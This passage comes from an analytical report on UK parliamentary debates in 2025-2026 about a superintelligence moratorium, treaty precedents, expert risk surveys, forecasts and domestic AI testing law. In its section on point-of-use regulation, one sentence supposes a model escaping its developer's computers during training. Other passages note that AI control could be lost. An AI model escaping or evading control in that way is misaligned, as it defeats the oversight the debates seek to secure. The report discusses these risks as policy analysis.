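Neville-Jones objected because she did not believe the United States would regulate AI while President Trump was in the White House. She thought it more likely to obstruct others who tried. Hunt admitted that these were "not exactly fertile times" for treaties, but said countries had reached agreements in times as bad or worse.

One of his examples was a nuclear treaty of the 1980s. He did not name it, but he must have meant the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It eliminated an entire category of nuclear weapons and introduced extensive verification, including on-site inspection, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. But only two countries had to agree to it, and it has since collapsed. The United States complained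 for years that Russia was violating the treaty and withdrew in 2019. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, reported that in August 2025 Russia abandoned its own moratorium on deploying such missiles. By then the US Army had taken a new launcher to the Philippines for exercises, and Russia had begun serial production of a new missile.

The treaty still held for about three decades, and a moratorium on superintelligence that lasted as long would give researchers a great deal of time. But when the treaty ended, the two countries returned to the kind of arms race they had been in before. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Hunt fears, the world might not recover from the first serious breach of a moratorium.

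His other example, the Chemical Weapons Convention, supports his argument better. It bans developing and producing chemical weapons as well as using them, and inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants because some chemicals have both peaceful and lethal uses. A treaty on AI would face a similar problem with chips and data centres. Hunt said that over 98% of nations had ratified the convention, which is very slightly too high. The Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance* lists 193 parties and four states that are not: Egypt, South Sudan, North Korea (which Markham had mentioned) and Israel, which has signed but not ratified it.

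Foster, citing Hinton, referred instead to a Geneva convention on the use of chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using such weapons but not possessing them. A treaty on that model would let states build superintelligence as long as they promised not to use it, which would offer little protection if the danger is that it acts by itself.

Even the stronger Chemical Weapons Convention has not stopped all cheating. Inspectors oversaw the elimination of the 1,308 tonnes of chemical weapons that Syria declared, but the Arms Control Association notes that undeclared chemicals remain. The world can survive that kind of violation, but a superintelligence treaty would have to catch nearly every serious violation before the work was finished.

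Clement-Jones chose the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He wrongly said that every country signed it within two years. The UN Environment Programme's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2009) records only 46 signatures, the last in September 1988. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Timor-Leste, the last of the 196 parties, joined in September 2009.

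His wider point still holds despite the mistake, since both the United States and the Soviet Union had joined by November 1988, during the Cold War. A treaty on superintelligence could likewise begin with the few countries that have the chips and the laboratories. Manufacturers could sell replacements for the banned gases, which made the ozone agreement easier. Specialised AI might provide many of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, but not the military advantage a government might hope to get from it.

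### How likely a catastrophe is

Strasburger gave the most detailed figures for the danger. He said that in a 2022 survey of AI researchers, a majority had put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. The survey was AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which went to people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Respondents divided 100% between five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Slightly less than a majority, 48%, gave at least 10% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 5%, and a quarter of respondents said zero.

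A different question from the same survey would have supported his claim better. AI Impacts asked a subset of respondents how likely it was that human inability to control future AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, so at least half said 10% or more.

Both numbers are rough. Only 738 of roughly 4,271 researchers replied, some of them in part, and worry about AI may have made people more or less willing to answer. A separate subset gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route, though this must be at least as likely as the same outcome through loss of control alone. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be noise, or may arise because people tend to find more specific stories more believable. Researchers who are good at building AI systems are also not necessarily good at predicting how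 those systems will affect the world.

Strasburger's argument did not depend on the exact figure. He said that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry, and the survey shows that a great many researchers put the risk higher than that. No peer estimated how far a moratorium would reduce the risk, which the survey cannot show.

### How much time there is

The peers' dates are hard to compare because they refer to different things. The table includes an oral question from Baroness Berger on 3 February, which Hansard (2026) also records.

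| Speaker | What they expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fairfax | Superintelligence | Possibly as early as 2030 |
| Clement-Jones | Superintelligence | Within five to ten years, according to many experts |
| Tarassenko | General AI at level 2 of the Google DeepMind scale | Probably the next generation of frontier models |
| Patel | Superintelligence | Uncertain, but the "timelines are long" |
| Lord Leong, replying for the government | AI that exceeds human capabilities | By 2030, according to some experts |
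| Berger | Superintelligence | Over the next couple of years |
| Lord Ranger of Northwood | AGI, which he equated with the singularity | 2040 to 2045, "if at all" |

Leong had said that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, but Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected within a couple of years. Ranger, a Conservative who had co-founded an alliance of small AI businesses, gave a much later date, which he attributed to "most experts". There was some support for a date in that region. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task by 2059. When the survey was repeated a year later, the date was 2047.

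By late 2026 some forecasters had moved far from Ranger's range. In November the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the contributors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown in development. They put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026).

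The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports later dates from a panel that spring, which considered when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of prediction, said 2047. But when the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that AI experts had expected too little progress and that superforecasters had missed by more. Revenue and test scores are easier to predict than superintelligence, so this is a reason to take the short forecasts seriously but does not prove them right.

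The dates matter a great deal to the case for a treaty. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If Fairfax was right about his five years, waiting for a more willing president would take three of them, and on the AI Futures Project's forecast it could take all the time left. The Chemical Weapons Convention took 17 years from the start of negotiations to take effect. At that pace, a superintelligence treaty whose negotiations began in 2026 would take effect in 2043, in the middle of the range Ranger gave.

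## Binding rules at home: what peers proposed and what ministers answered

Parliament can impose duties on AI developers in Britain without waiting for a treaty, and several peers who doubted that a moratorium would work still wanted it to do so. Most of their proposals would legally require something that companies now do voluntarily.

### Access, testing and disclosure

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can examine a frontier model only if the company that built it agrees. According to Hansard, Tarassenko asked ministers on 29 January 2026 to consult on legally requiring companies to open their models for safety testing, and on putting AISI on a statutory footing. A statutory footing would protect AISI from ministers, who could currently close it at short notice.

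By 4 June Tarassenko had proposed a private member's bill to make AISI an independent body that would test advanced AI before and after release and advise Parliament and the government. The bill failed in the ballot, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). He did not mention compulsory access when he described it, and without that power even an independent AISI would need developers' permission to test their systems. He also wanted AISI to advise on whether AI designed by other AI was safe to use or should be banned. Ministers could then act, if necessary, with "Henry VIII powers", which let them change Acts of Parliament without passing a new one. This would be quick, but peers tend to dislike such powers. In the same debate Clement-Jones warned of a "Henry VIII power grab" in a different bill.

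Earlier that spring Anthropic had released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, and AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, took this as evidence that companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour supporter of ControlAI's campaign, had warned minutes earlier that a greedier company might release such a model to everyone. Watson's argument is stronger, because a testing law matters most for a developer that would otherwise refuse testing, and Anthropic's caution is little evidence of how that developer would behave.

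On 3 February, Berger asked for independent testing before and after release, and compared AI with medical research and weapons manufacturing (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She said that leading AI companies had repeatedly made and broken safety pledges. Testing after release would help because users find abilities that testers missed. But Berger did not say what should happen to a model that failed, and testing can't keep such a model from being released unless somebody has the power to block it. Testing tied to release would also miss a model that a company used only for its own research.

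On 29 January, Neville-Jones argued that the law should require AI researchers to tell the government, but not the public, what they were doing and how far they had got. Under her proposal, companies that only use AI would have to report their uses and undergo normal audits.

The need for confidential reporting became clearer in November 2026, when Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its use of AI. Byrne published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). A company may have good reason to hide its methods from competitors, but not from the government. Audit is harder to apply because auditors need an agreed standard, and none exists for judging whether a very capable AI system is under control.

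Viscount Colville of Culross, a crossbencher, asked on 3 February whether Britain might copy California, where developers of frontier models have to publish a model's intended uses and an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing it. He called the law the California AI Transparency Act, but that act is about identifying AI-generated content, and he must have meant the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which California passed in 2025. Publication would let outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct, although the company would still be assessing itself. It would also add very little work for the biggest developers, since they already have to do it in California. Lord Leong, the government whip who answered, said "we must do more" and then talked about investment and skills.

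Harding's proposed commission, modelled on Mary Warnock's embryology committee, would put no immediate duty on anybody. She thought AISI could find out what AI models do, but ethicists, philosophers and social scientists should help decide what the models ought to do. When she suggested this on 26 January, the technology minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that AISI already worked with other research institutes and that this was "bearing great fruit", according to Parallel Parliament. Lloyd's answer missed Harding's point about ethics because it only described more research.

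A commission's main weakness is that it would be slow. Warnock's committee began work in 1982 and reported in 1984, but Parliament did not legislate until 1990. Harding was content with a careful process, and on 4 June asked for a commission followed by a green paper and a white paper. Tarassenko had just said in the same debate that Anthropic saw a better than even chance of AI improving itself recursively by 2028. The government could, however, set up a commission and require testing at the same time.

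### How far Lord Holmes's bill reaches

Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill is the broadest of the domestic proposals, but it would do little about extinction. It would create an AI Authority to co-ordinate existing regulators and accredit independent auditors. Holmes argued for a cross-sector bill on 4 June, when he also wanted to put principles such as transparency and accountability into law, have businesses appoint AI responsible officers, and use labelling to protect creative work. His examples of harm included young people who don't know that AI has rejected them for jobs, and artists whose work companies take without paying.

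These are real problems that the law should probably deal with. But a frontier developer could appoint its officer, label its products and still train a system it could not control. The bill does not single out the most powerful models or give anyone the power to halt their development.

Seventeen members spoke before the minister that day. Most wanted legislation, but their proposals differed so much that the government would have had to choose between them. Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, wanted a short law directing existing regulators to apply a set of principles, without creating a new regulator. The Bishop of Hereford wanted guardrails at the point of development, because the risks experts warn about are not confined to one sector. Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, for Labour, asked ministers to consider compulsory testing of high-risk AI before release, which she said the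 United States had just introduced. Lord Taylor of Warwick, who sits without a party, described the new American scheme as voluntary and wanted Britain to go further.

### The case for regulating use

Ministers defended point-of-use regulation mainly by arguing that AI has many different uses. On 8 January, as Hansard records, Leong called it a general-purpose technology with uses in every sector. He said data protection and equality law already protect people when AI systems help to make decisions about jobs or credit. Lloyd said on 4 June that sector regulators understand the risks, consumers and competition in their own markets. The government had written to 19 of them in January to ask how they would enable safe innovation with AI.

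This is a good argument about most AI. A medicines regulator will know much more than a new AI authority about how a faulty drug-interaction checker could harm a heart patient.

Ministers relied on AISI for frontier models and said it had tested more than 30, giving much the same figure in November 2025 and June 2026. Leong sometimes claimed more. On 3 February he said that AISI had carried out more than 30 tests in the last couple of months. On 22 January he assured peers that it did "all the necessary tests to ensure safety before any products are rolled out", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). AISI cannot guarantee that, because no company has to submit a model. Lloyd had better evidence when she said that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards in response to AISI's findings. AISI clearly does useful work, but Lloyd did not say how often companies had ignored its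 advice or released a model without showing it to AISI.

Clement-Jones interrupted Leong on 8 January to ask whether the focus on users gave developers of general AI "a free pass". Leong replied that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still working out which of them to regulate. He personally thought it would be very difficult for a single bill to cover everything. This is a reasonable objection to Holmes's bill, but Labour had already chosen a layer when it promised in its manifesto to introduce rules for a handful of companies developing the most powerful models.

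On 29 January Clement-Jones put his objection more strongly, arguing that once an AI system surpasses human intelligence in every domain, people will have lost the ability to control it and so cannot regulate how it is used. A weaker version of his argument applies already, even if ministers answer that no such system exists. A sector regulator has little to do until somebody in its sector uses a product. If a model escaped from its developer's computers during training, before any hospital or bank had used it, none of the regulators that ministers listed would have had the job of preventing the escape.

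Holmes pressed Lloyd on a similar gap on 4 June, asking what happens in a field with no competent regulator. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a parliamentary monitoring site, Lloyd replied that consistency is not always the most important principle and that each market's regulator is well placed to apply its own statutory duties. She did not say who would act in a field without one.

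Stevenson doubted that the existing regulators could cope. Ofcom, which oversees online safety, already had more than enough to do. It works through codes of conduct that take too long to write and that companies can challenge in court. Its forum with the competition, data protection and financial regulators has no statutory backing, and the members cannot share powers, so Stevenson compared it to a think tank. Lloyd answered that Ofcom had recruited experts and was getting more resources. More staff would ease the workload but would not give Ofcom authority over how a company trains a frontier model.

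### Whether the lack of rules hurts business

Ministers said they did not want to stifle innovation. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, argued on 8 January that their delay was harming business, because companies had to prepare for potentially heavy-handed rules without knowing what they would be or when they would come. Browne said on 26 January that a lack of regulation can impede innovation when everyone expects tighter rules later. He added that many of the people developing AI had asked for tighter controls.

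Colgrain's argument is against uncertainty, which ministers could also end by announcing that they would never legislate, but that would do nothing for safety. Companies that ask for regulation may also expect it to burden their smaller rivals more. Young warned that red tape favours established firms that can afford compliance departments over "scrappy upstarts". On 17 November 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), another peer had blamed the EU's AI Act for a 20% fall in the formation of AI companies. These are reasons for care with an economy-wide law, but they are much weaker objections to duties on a handful of frontier developers that can all afford the legal costs.

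### What happened to the consultation

On 17 November 2025 Holmes asked when the promised consultation on AI legislation would appear and when a bill would follow, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records. Lloyd would not give a date for a bill, but said she would keep Parliament updated on "the timings of any consultations".

On 22 January Baroness Ritchie reminded Leong of what she called the government's promise to consult and legislate on AGI and superintelligence, and asked for a timetable. The manifesto had not used either term, but Leong did not correct her. He described the existing approach and did not mention the consultation. Four days later Clement-Jones complained that 18 months had passed without a consultation or a draft bill. Lloyd said she would update peers "should and when we bring forward a consultation", which left open whether there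 would be one. Ten weeks earlier, ministers had only declined to say when they would consult.

Berger asked on 3 February when regulation would come, and Leong said that the government would legislate "where necessary". The King's Speech in May contained no AI bill. It announced a regulating for growth bill, which would let businesses try out new products in "sandboxes", controlled settings with adapted rules. On 4 June, Alexander asked for the date of the consultation and did not get one. Harper asked Lloyd why the government had dropped its original commitment. Lloyd answered that AI is a general-purpose technology and that regulators understand their sectors. Both were already true when Labour made the commitment in 2024, so they do not explain why it changed its mind.

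On 16 July a peer without a party pointed out that AISI has no power to compel companies, and asked when regulation would come. The minister replied that "we will legislate where we need to", according to Westminster Brief, and later promised to look for gaps in the law. Neither side mentioned the consultation promised earlier. The minister left room for a bill but did not say what would show that one was needed.

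### The government's position in late 2026

That month Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the science and technology department responsible for the consultation. Peers asked an urgent question about this (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). Kanishka Narayan, already a junior AI minister, moved up to a post that lets him attend Cabinet.

On 14 September *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee's MPs and peers were concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, and their summary does not mention extinction. But they complained that developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, and that the law does not target the people who create the systems. The same complaint is the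 main objection to point-of-use regulation in the debates on superintelligence, so a law that satisfied the committee might address both sets of concerns. The government had two months to respond and missed the deadline.

Goldsmith had meanwhile asked in writing what discussions ministers were having with other governments about regulating superintelligent AI. Lord Wood of Anfield replied for the Foreign Office on 28 September, according to UK Parliament. He repeated that existing regulators oversee most AI at the point of use and said AISI shared information about frontier models with its counterparts abroad. He did not mention superintelligence or any talks about regulating it.

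Others in government showed signs of doubt. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

On 18 November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed what the law lacked. The list included statutory powers to access models (which Tarassenko had proposed), independent verification of safety claims, and safety evidence before release. The MPs also identified two gaps that most of the peers' proposals had left open: no controls on models that companies use internally, and no power to stop.

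On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. He read from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. They believed, though highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations", The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

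Burnham proposed four international guardrails, set out in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good. Burnham hopes the G20 will agree to these in 2027 as a "Manchester Compact". The guardrails on openness and incident reporting and on independent checks closely resemble what Neville-Jones, Colville and Berger had wanted from British law.

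At home, however, he only asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. The only bill he promised to pass was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires essential services and data centres to improve their cyber defences but does not require developers to show that their models are safe. His announcement did not mention a domestic AI bill. Seeking international agreement first makes some sense, since most frontier developers are abroad. But California made developers publish their assessments without waiting for the rest of the world, and a British law on testing would give Burnham something concrete to show the G20.

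Lynch (2026) reported in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction from the technology* that Narayan, two days after Burnham spoke, suggested he was worried about AI causing human extinction. In January Fairfax had asked ministers to recognise that threat publicly, and Leong had answered that the MI5 warning was about responsibility and not "panic or science fiction scenarios". Narayan went further than Leong, but a minister can express a worry without committing the government to anything. In early December 2026 a developer in Britain could still refuse to let AISI test a frontier model before its release.
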